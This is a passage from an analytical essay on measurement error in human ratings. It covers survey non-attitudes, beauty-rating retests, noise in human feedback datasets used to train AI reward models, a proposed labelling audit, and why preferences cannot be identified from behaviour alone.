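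Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many survey answers do not reflect an opinion. He studied Americans who answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, the correlation between answers two years apart was weak, and the correlation over four years was about the same. Gradual changes of mind would have made the four-year correlation lower. Converse concluded that a minority held fixed opinions while the rest answered more or less at random. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later work suggesting that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

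Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that unreliable questions could produce the same pattern. If 30% of people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random, with equally varied answers in both groups, the overall correlation between two rounds of answers is 0.30. It is also 0.30 if everyone has a fixed opinion but each answer has a reliability of 0.30, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which is the case.

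### Telling the accounts apart

Beauty ratings make such problems easier to solve, because one person can rate many pictures. If Ruth rates 60 photographs twice, at random both times, her two sets of ratings will correlate above 0.26 only about 2% of the time. Suppose she rates them in several sessions, weeks apart, answering two versions of a question that are meant to ask the same thing. Before the first session, the researcher asks whether she would rate the first picture above or below a randomly chosen number. The correlations in this table are invented, but the pattern in each row follows from the account.

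| Account | Same wording, early sessions | Same wording, later sessions | Different wordings | Effect of the random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference with noise | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Small, if any |
| Discovered through experience | 0.50 | 0.80 | Low at first, then 0.80 | Fades with experience |
| Constructed when asked | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Depends on what the number brings to mind |
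| Arbitrary at first, then coherent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Shifts all later ratings together |
| No opinion | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unpredictable, and doesn't last |

Retesting with the same wording can't distinguish a stable preference from a constructed one. If the question directs Ruth's attention to colour each time, she may keep constructing the same answer. The researcher therefore uses two wordings and divides the correlation between them by the reliability of the ratings, as in the correction for attenuation. In the third row this gives 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, so the two wordings produce related but different evaluations. A result of 1 would mean that both wordings put the pictures in the same order. Ratings could still differ by a constant amount, such as half a point on every picture, which would appear only in the averages.

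The arbitrary-but-coherent account is also less troubling for ratings than for prices. Unlike a dollar, a 5 for beauty has no fixed meaning outside the experiment, so the level of a person's ratings is partly arbitrary anyway. If the random number raises all of Ruth's ratings by a point without changing their order, it may have changed her cut-points rather than her taste. In that case, her pairwise choices would stay the same.

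Existing results rule out some of these accounts for some pictures. Leder and colleagues' participants rated faces and abstract paintings fairly consistently a week apart. People without opinions could hardly have been so consistent, since few would remember their ratings of 200 items for a week. But someone with clear tastes overall can still have no opinion about a particular picture. A researcher could offer a "no opinion" button, because otherwise a 4 may mean either that the rater finds the picture moderately beautiful or that they don't care. Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding such an option to surveys greatly changes the distribution of answers.

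Construction is most plausible where pictures are hard to tell apart. For example, when people rated Pombo and colleagues' photographs of one fashion model, their ratings depended less on their earlier ratings and more on the answer they had just given. People with art training were less affected by having to give reasons, which gives the discovery account some support, although they may have had steadier tastes before the training. For varied photographs and faces, a stable preference with noise is a good approximation over a week or two. It is a riskier assumption for unfamiliar art, for near-identical pictures and over longer periods.

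### The inner rational agent

If preferences depend on context, calling the effect of context an error needs justification. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) make this point in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, which criticises economists who accept that people choose inconsistently but still try to recover the preferences people would reveal if they reasoned perfectly. They argue that these economists treat a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences, and that psychology provides no evidence that such an agent exists.

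In their discussion, a person with perfect information, attention and self-control might still want cake when the cake is at the front of a cafeteria display, and fruit when the fruit is there. Logic doesn't require desires to ignore where food is placed, so better reasoning wouldn't necessarily remove the effect, and it is unclear why we should call it a mistake. The same objection applies to the measurement equation. If the harbour moves Ruth more after a cheerful caption than after a gloomy one, there may be no feeling independent of the caption for u to represent.

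The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that correcting choices doesn't require an inner agent. An economist can look for particular mistakes, such as false beliefs, and ask what the person would prefer without them. This works well when the mistake is easy to identify, as with the caption that wrongly attributed the colours of a sunset to smog. It doesn't work for two accurate captions that draw attention to different things, because there is no false belief to correct.

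The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel set out a method in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) that handles that case better. Roughly, it ranks one option above another only if people never choose the lower option when the higher one is available, whatever the framing. Suppose the harbour's long-run average rating is 4.8 with one accurate caption and 4.2 with another, while the forest always averages 4.5 and the car park 2.1. The harbour and the forest both rank above the car park under either caption. But the order of the harbour and the forest depends on the caption, so the method leaves them unranked and doesn't treat either caption's effect as an error.

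This answers the criticism but leaves some questions open, and the more framings a researcher allows, the fewer pairs will have a definite order. A researcher who needs a single number can instead specify the conditions, for example that Ruth sees the harbour alone, without a caption, after a neutral picture. Context effects are then errors only relative to those conditions. The researcher has to choose the conditions based on the purpose of the measurement, because Ruth's ratings can't provide a reason for choosing them.

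## Checking the human feedback used to train AI

The people who judge AI outputs make the same kinds of error as people who rate photographs. Chew and colleagues split these errors into parts in a model of human labelling, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*:

label = true value + item difficulty + rater tendency + occasion noise

Item difficulty is the error that an ambiguous item causes in every rater's judgements. Rater tendency is the error that comes from a rater's lasting habits, such as strictness. Occasion noise is random error that can be detected only from repeated judgements, and most training datasets have hardly any of these.

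### Different scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases in which one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. One was PRISM, in which people chatted with AI models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 that the rater couldn't see (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The other came from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people score the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100.

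Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference, in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

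They chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences, and they regard a larger gap as more than ordinary noise. But noise that follows a bell curve exceeds one standard deviation about a third of the time. When Pombo's participants rated the same photographs twice, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.91 on a seven-point scale, or 15 points on the PRISM slider. About 32% of those repeated beauty ratings would therefore count as inconsistent, so rates of 19.9% and 35.7% are not surprising.

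The PRISM figures also conflict. If only 19.9% of the pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by at least 59 points on average for the overall average to be 23.7. Yet the 44 inconsistent pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined most closely differed by 35 on average. In their appendix, they repeat the PRISM analysis at the same similarity threshold and find 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 54.9%. The median and average in the table probably come from this larger set.

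Most of the larger set probably consists of pairs of different answers to the same prompt, rather than repeated judgements. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each PRISM conversation began with one prompt and up to four answers from different models, which the person scored together. The 8,011 conversations would supply about 48,000 pairs of answers to the same opening prompt, close to the 43,933 in the appendix. If the appendix's pairs came from these opening prompts, the 54.9% mainly reflects people giving different scores to different answers, as the researchers intended.

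The 19.9% figure has a milder version of this problem. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the person may have scored one answer higher because it was better.

In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons came from just seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs to be equivalent. They expected people to score the other four differently because, for example, one request described cruelty to an animal in more graphic detail. In 106 of the 392 comparisons from those four pairs, the rater scored the worse request more than 15 points higher. That is the expected answer, but the 35.7% counts it as inconsistent. (The main text defines this category differently from the appendix, but only the appendix's definition fits the average scores.)

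The equivalent pairs are a better test of wording:

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

One person scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The average scores also differ by 15 points, so the wording shifted people's scores in a consistent direction. The two versions may have given people different information, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output. For the app, the averages are almost equal, so the individual differences mostly cancelled out. The request about the executives' education is harmless, and most people scored both versions near zero, so the two scores could not differ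 much.

### Identical answers with different scores

To rule out differences between the answers, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 with the same prompt, answer and model. They sorted these pairs into four categories, two of which, non-attitudes and constructed preferences, come from survey research.

| Category | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
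| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

It is hard to think of a preference that would produce all three of the greeting's scores. But the 57% isn't an estimate of how many ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes, because the table includes only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings. The greeting probably accounts for three of the 25 pairs, since three scores make three pairs.

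The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement of what people could plausibly care about. The researchers classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they regard this pattern as support for their categories. But they classified responses as non-attitudes because they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference about such content, so the pattern follows largely from the method. Someone who slipped while moving the slider would also look the same as someone with no opinion.

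Some of the 44 pairs may not be repeats over time either. After the opening turn, people in PRISM saw two answers from the same model at each step, and a model sometimes produces the same text twice. Several of the prompts are mid-conversation replies, such as "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person." Few people would type that sentence in two separate conversations. If the two identical answers appeared side by side, the rater may have assumed they differed and guessed which was better. That would still be an error, but it wouldn't show that the rater's opinion had changed.

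### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, because nobody in PluriHarms scored the same request twice. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

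inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / variance expected for a random set of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to all the requests in a theme, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as a sign of real preferences. But Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the requests were. They had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from completely benign to clearly harmful, and selected the 150 from these. A careful rater should therefore give the requests in a theme different scores, which would raise the ratio and count against the rater.

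The ratio also favours strict raters, because scores can't go above 100. Suppose Ruth scores nine requests 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and the five most harmful belong to one theme. Tom agrees with her about everything but scores each request 30 points higher, up to the limit of 100.

| | Scores within the theme | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.33 |
| Tom | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 0.15 |

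Neither rater has any random error, but Tom appears about twice as consistent. Dividing by each rater's own variance doesn't fix this, because the limit compresses Tom's scores more within the harmful theme than elsewhere.

This could explain much of what Ghafouri and colleagues found. The ratio correlated at −0.65 with a rater's average harm score, and the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher than the other half. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements, but the same figures would appear if strict raters' scores had reached the top of the scale.

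The 18.6% seems to add together the results of two opposite filters. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". Compared with drawing from all raters, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and removing the more consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%.

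Even that number is hard to interpret, because the filter kept only the stricter half of the raters. That was bound to change verdicts near the cut-off, and Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their requests from the middle three of the 11 harm levels. A fairer test would compare this filter with one that removes the same number of raters at random and one that keeps the average strictness the same. It would also measure consistency by having people score the same requests again.

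### Repeated choices about kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) planned their repeated questions in advance. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the position of the patients so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

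On average, people departed from their most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. An ordinary retest figure would be higher, because it measures how often two answers from the same person disagree. Someone who gives the less common answer 20% of the time will disagree with themselves in about 32% of pairs of answers (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and someone who gives it 6% of the time will do so in about 11%. Someone who chose all six answers by tossing a coin would depart from their most common answer only 34% of the time on average, because whichever answer came up more often would count as their usual one.

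People changed their answers more often when the choice was difficult, when they seemed to weigh more of the facts and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude from this that the changes are more than random noise. But random noise would also produce the effect of difficulty, since even people with fixed preferences switch most often between options they value almost equally.

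To look for changes in values, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The model estimates how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then compared how often a person's models from two sessions chose the same patient in 10,000 new comparisons, after allowing for chance agreement. They divided people at the median on both measures:

| | Similar models across sessions | Different models across sessions |
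|---|---|---|
| Steady answers to repeated comparisons | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unsteady answers to repeated comparisons | 55 people | 153 people |

This separates a person who makes random slips from one whose priorities have changed in principle, but noise affects both measures. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so someone who answers erratically will get a different model each time even if their values stay the same. This could be why the two measures correlate at 0.65 and why so many people are unsteady on both. The researchers could test this by simulating people with fixed values and the same amount of noise, then counting how many fall into each group.

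Another piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. In the group that was unsteady on both measures, the total change in the weights since the first session rose over time (r = 0.74). But this total adds up squared changes, which can't be negative, so it never falls, even if a person's weights move back and forth at random.

The best evidence of real change is that models from sessions further apart agreed less. If the differences were only random error, the length of the gap wouldn't matter. The relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12), but it fits the finding that predictions for the group that was unsteady on both measures became clearly less accurate with time in three of four tests.

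Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show why someone changed. Many of the people with steady answers relied on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later choices, or they may have been tired, which would make the earlier choices a better guide. Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people about their reasoning, although people often explain their choices wrongly.

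Unsteady answers also limit what an AI model can learn. Models trained on individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. Part of this gap arises because unsteady answers lower the maximum accuracy any model can reach.

### A retest after three days

Keswani's participants judged patients, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of choices between AI outputs, the kind of choice that developers use to train chatbots. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer drew on stored personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants saw 75 of these comparisons again, without being shown their earlier choices.

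| Original answer | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The 95% interval for the overall figure is about 57% to 79% if all the comparisons are independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. The interval for the difference between "slightly" and "much" is about −7 to 37 percentage points, so the retest doesn't establish that strong preferences are steadier, although it would be unsurprising if they were. Some of the people who didn't repeat their preference may have said the answers were about the same, which is a smaller change than a reversal.

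Because of the retest, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" judgements, where it predicted 72.8% of people's choices. This is close to the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own choices, but a perfect model might score higher. If people are equally inconsistent on every comparison and ties are left aside, they must give their usual answer 85% of the time to repeat themselves 73.9% of the time, so a perfect model would be right 85% of the time. If they instead have fixed opinions on about half of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest, a perfect model would be right 74% of the time. A third round of judgements would help show which is closer to the truth.

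Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people from PRISM and had them talk to four AI models at once, then both rank and rate the conversations in the same session. The two methods agreed on the favourite model in 68.8% of trials. Disagreements could come from the change of format as well as random error, so this comparison isn't a retest.

The same people were much more consistent about general statements. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% of participants edited the statement when given the chance, mostly in small ways. A person can also hold the same general view for years and still be unsure which of two similar answers fits it better.

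### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people who compare AI answers show choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better of two answers in 20 comparisons. After half of the comparisons, a new page asked them to justify their choice. The page usually displayed the answer they had chosen, but four times per person it displayed the rejected answer under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants did not report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

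This doesn't show that any of the original choices were wrong. People could see both answers when they chose, but had only one answer and their memory to go on when they wrote the justification. Ordinary labelling projects also record each choice when the person makes it, and nobody swaps it afterwards.

The justifications suggest that many people remembered something of their real choice. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), people described the answer they had originally chosen, and in 42 (21%) they described the swapped one. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match to either. AI models did most of this sorting before a manual check, so the exact shares are uncertain. Even so, developers who ask for a written justification can't take a fluent one as proof that the label is reliable.

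Wu took the comparisons from a public dataset that already included human choices. Wu's participants agreed with those choices only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Wu didn't repeat any comparisons, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise and how much reflects differences in taste.

To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on them. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

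| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently from the uncorrupted model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 20% | 2.5 | not given |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Wu regards the small falls as a warning that developers could miss serious corruption. There is also a more reassuring explanation. If a share s of the labels is reversed at random, then

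recorded share = s + (1 − 2s) × true share

Suppose 73% of people prefer the first answer and 30% of the labels are reversed. The recorded share is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.73, or 59%. Most labels still favor the first answer, so a reward model with enough data will still rank it higher, but the difference between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1 to about 0.37. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it hardly changes until the reversed share approaches 50%, when the labels contain no information.

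The shrinking difference in scores can still cause harm because other errors can overturn a small difference more easily. In Wu's experiments, the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu also used each corrupted reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. The picks got worse as Wu reversed more labels, and at 50% they were no better than random. Developers should therefore check the size of the score differences as well as accuracy.

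Wrong labels did far more harm when Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs hardest to separate. The smaller model then ranked 40% of the test pairs differently, almost as many as when half of all the labels were reversed at random. Real raters find close pairs harder, but a rater who can't decide will pick each answer about half the time. Wu reversed every label in the group, which is more like a systematic error that all raters share, such as choosing the longer answer when unsure.

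### A cheap audit of the labels

A developer can measure several of these errors for about a tenth of the cost of collecting the data. Suppose 50 people each make 200 choices between two AI answers, at $0.50 per choice, for $5,000 in total. About a week later, each person judges 20 of their own pairs again, which adds $500. Ten of these pairs are unchanged, five have the positions of the two answers swapped, and five have a reworded question.

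Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a similar scheme, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. They allow repeats within one session if at least 20 other items separate them. Waiting a week between repeats is safer, since people relied partly on memory even when Pombo's team had them rate 75 pictures in between.

The developer should choose the repeated pairs at random, because picking pairs with surprising labels would make people look less consistent than they are, through regression to the mean. The audit should include a "no preference" button and a few extra pairs in which both answers are identical. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used identical pairs to check that raters recognised them as identical. In the audit, such pairs would also show how often people invent a difference, as some PRISM users may have done.

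The reworded question has to mean the same thing as the original. Ghafouri and colleagues reasonably pair "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response assist the user effectively?" They also treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, but an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. Some loss of agreement is normal. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between raters from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters thought the task was the same.

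| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People change their minds on unchanged pairs, mostly where they had a slight preference | Random error in close decisions | Collect more judgements of close pairs |
| They change their minds just as often where they had a strong preference | Carelessness, confusion or no real opinion | Review the instructions and the type of content |
| They change more often when the answers swap positions | A habit of favouring one side | Randomise the positions for everyone |
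| They change more often when the question is reworded | The two wordings suggest different standards | Ask raters what each wording meant to them |
| They rarely change but disagree with each other | Lasting differences in taste, or in how they read the question | Ask for reasons before averaging the labels |

With 50 people, the audit has 500 unchanged pairs, 250 pairs with swapped positions and 250 pairs with new wording. If people repeat about 80% of their choices, the developer can detect an extra drop of about six percentage points in that rate from swapping or rewording. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reversed the order in all of its repeats. This worked because people were consistent. If they hadn't been, nobody could have told whether the order or random error was responsible.

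Position probably has only a small effect on people's rankings. Kirk and colleagues found that people gave their top ranking to the model in the last of four positions 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Randomising the positions is easy and stops even a small effect from favouring one model.

Twenty repeats are too few to rank individual raters. Flagging anyone who makes the same choice on 12 or fewer of the 20 will catch about 87% of people who answer at random, but also about 3% of those who normally make the same choice 80% of the time. The developer should give flagged raters a second set of repeats before discarding their work.

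When a change in presentation gives raters relevant information, the developer should decide which version matches real use. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same advertisement at different points in the same AI answer, with or without a "Sponsored" label. When the advertisement was labelled, people preferred it closer to the end of the answer. If users will see the label, raters should see it too.

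Repeating a comparison can't reveal an error that people make every time. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, each additional 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that people chose it. Longer answers may have been more useful, or people may have mistaken length for quality. To find out, the developer can add pairs in which one answer is a copy of the other, padded with words that add no information. If people prefer the padded copies, their labels are biased toward length.

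The same limitation applies to AI judges. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), an AI model that scored research papers twice was more consistent than human raters, but the paper warns that the model could be repeating the same bias. Swapping the order of the answers is a more demanding test. When Ai and colleagues did this with eight leading AI models, even the most consistent ones reversed about a quarter of their decisions.

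## Inferring values from answers that contain error

Suppose Ruth gives a 6 to a painting with a museum's label beside it and a 4 to an equally skilful painting without one. She may prefer the first painting, or the label may have affected her ratings. A researcher can measure the label's effect by assigning labels at random. If the effect is two points, it accounts for the whole difference between the ratings, but the researcher still doesn't know how much Ruth values either painting. At least three explanations fit. Her latent preference for both paintings could be 4, with the label adding two points. It could be 6, with the lack of a label subtracting two points. Or it could be 5, with the label adding one point and the lack of one subtracting one.

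| Explanation | Painting with the label | Painting without it |
|---|---|---|
| The label makes her overrate a painting | 4 + 2 | 4 + 0 |
| She underrates paintings that have no label | 6 + 0 | 6 − 2 |
| She values a painting's place in a museum | 6 + 0 | 4 + 0 |

All three rows predict the same ratings, so having Ruth repeat them can't show which row is correct. Statisticians call it an identification problem when several combinations of hidden quantities would produce exactly the same data. The correct row still matters to anyone who acts on the ratings. For example, a friend buying Ruth a painting should pay extra for one that once hung in a museum only if the third row is correct.

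### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the worth of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. To set aside noise and missing data, they assume that an observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer still can't work out what the person wants, because for every reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

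When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that some absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible. One is that Ruth wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that her only wish is to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds. A third is that she hates everything she does and always picks what she hates most. Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour, and these three add only a few symbols to that description.

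Simplicity doesn't settle the direction of Ruth's preferences either. We can take any sensible explanation of her ratings, swap her likes and dislikes, and suppose that she aims for the worst result instead of the best. The two reversals cancel out, so the new explanation predicts the same ratings, and its program is hardly any longer. For example, Ruth might love the car park and dislike the harbour, but give high numbers to the pictures she dislikes.

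Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion also depends on the sensible explanation being longer than the absurd ones, which they argue for but don't prove. Their main reason is that the sensible explanation must include many details about biases, such as why an arbitrary number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But Ruth's behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to generate it might involve her real wishes and biases. Simplicity would then favour the sensible explanation over the three absurd ones, but would still barely distinguish it from its mirror image.

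### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake. People constantly judge each other's wishes and errors, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The weak assumption that people generally give higher ratings to pictures they like more is enough to exclude the mirror image. Dealing with the museum label requires a more specific assumption. If we assume that being in a museum is no part of what Ruth values, we can exclude the third row of the table and conclude that she likes the two paintings equally. A researcher who only wants to compare the paintings needs no further assumption. To decide whether both are worth 4 or both are worth 6, the researcher also has to specify which condition is free of distortion.

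*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a broader assumption called resource rationality, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This assumption predicts particular kinds of mistake, such as relying on habit to avoid effortful planning, and makes it implausible that people consistently aim for what they dislike. It also gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. That may be unwise for beauty, since students who deliberated about Chinese characters rated them less consistently than students who followed their first impression.

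Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help us infer what they value. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. She would take the same action in both cases but reach it through different reasoning. To tell the two cases apart in a real person, we would have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour.

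Experiments provide information that observation can't, but they also depend on assumptions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns which tend to succeed. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes a third of all failures for successes. The option then seems to her to succeed 0.4 + 0.6/3, or 60%, of the time. Her choices follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options really do succeed that often, so an observer who sees only choices can only guess which user is which.

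Biechy and colleagues propose a test for bias in which one option fails many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it. A user with confirmation bias discounts failures more the surer she is that the option is good, so she keeps choosing it if she was confident enough at the start. But the test cannot detect a bias toward overlooking a fixed share of successes, because a user with that bias sees the forced failures as accurately as anyone. The test also depends on already knowing what counts as a success, which is the point in dispute with the museum label.

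*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested whether developers can learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. It trained a model to reproduce how a person turns goals into actions. Using the learned model gave more accurate estimates of the person's goals than using a wrong assumption about the bias, but the approximations it required reduced accuracy by more than this gain. The paper recommends combining learning with what researchers already know about biases.

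*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that irrationality, when correctly modelled, can improve estimates of what people want. As a simple example, how often Ruth slips when choosing between two pictures indicates how much she prefers one to the other.

### Methods for correcting the answers

Each of the usual correction methods also makes an assumption about which part of an answer is the error.

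| Method | What it assumes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Errors are independent and cancel out | Any bias that most answers share |
| Weighting raters by estimated reliability | Each comparison has one right answer | Biases that most raters share |
| Reducing the weight of suspect answers | Someone can recognise a biased answer | Biases that nobody recognises |
| Modelling each rater separately | Each rater has a stable taste and gives enough answers | Biases that a rater repeats |
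| Keeping every answer | Nothing about who is right | All errors, including random ones |

If museum labels raise most people's ratings by two points, weighting raters by reliability may be less accurate than plain averaging, because a rater who ignores the labels will disagree with the rest and appear unreliable.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use this kind of weighting on comparisons of AI answers. They estimate the right answers and the raters' accuracy together, because each depends on the other. Suppose the method currently puts Ruth's accuracy at 0.9 and Tom's and Ines's at 0.6. Ruth votes for the harbour over the forest, and the other two vote for the forest. Leaving out ties and treating the two answers as equally likely beforehand, the probability of these votes is

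if the harbour is right: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

if the forest is right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability that the harbour is right is therefore 0.144/0.180, or 0.80, and Ruth's single vote outweighs the other two. The method then gives Ruth credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and Tom and Ines 0.2 each. A rater's new accuracy is their average credit over all the pairs they judged. The method repeats both steps until the estimates settle. (The full version estimates a separate accuracy for each possible right answer, so it can allow for someone who declares too many ties.)

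Next, the method decides how much each pair should count in training. Ruth has 0.9 of the total reliability of 2.1, so the harbour gets a share of 0.43 and the forest 0.57. The disagreement between them is the entropy of these shares, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split:

H = −0.43 · log₂(0.43) − 0.57 · log₂(0.57) = 0.985

weight = ½ · (tanh(1 − H) + 1) = 0.51

A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, so a pair that splits the raters almost evenly still gets more than half that weight. The two steps can also give different results. Here the method labels the harbour as the winner, although the forest has the larger share of the weighted votes.

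Huang and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets with about 22,000 comparisons in total. One model trained with it beat GPT-4's answers in 38.3% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, after a correction for length, compared with 35.6% for ordinary training. Most of the other results also improved, but a few fell slightly. The method dropped far more comparisons as ties (29% instead of 12% in one dataset), which may explain part of the gain. One dataset didn't identify the raters, so they treated everyone listed in the same position as one person. A higher win rate on a benchmark also doesn't show that the method recovered what any rater valued.

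They write that the inferred answer isn't meant to be the one objectively correct answer, but the equations still treat every departure from it as a mistake. Suppose Ines's taste in paintings is the reverse of the majority's, so she matches the inferred answer only 20% of the time. When she votes for the forest, the method multiplies the odds in favour of the harbour by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so her consistent votes count as evidence for the picture she likes less.

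This is a real risk in the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, by Xu, Santosh and Plank, cites an analysis of the same datasets in which raters disagreed about more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of these disagreements looked like pure error.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjust the weight of each answer instead of each rater. They add a factor β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

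P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (score of A − score of B)))

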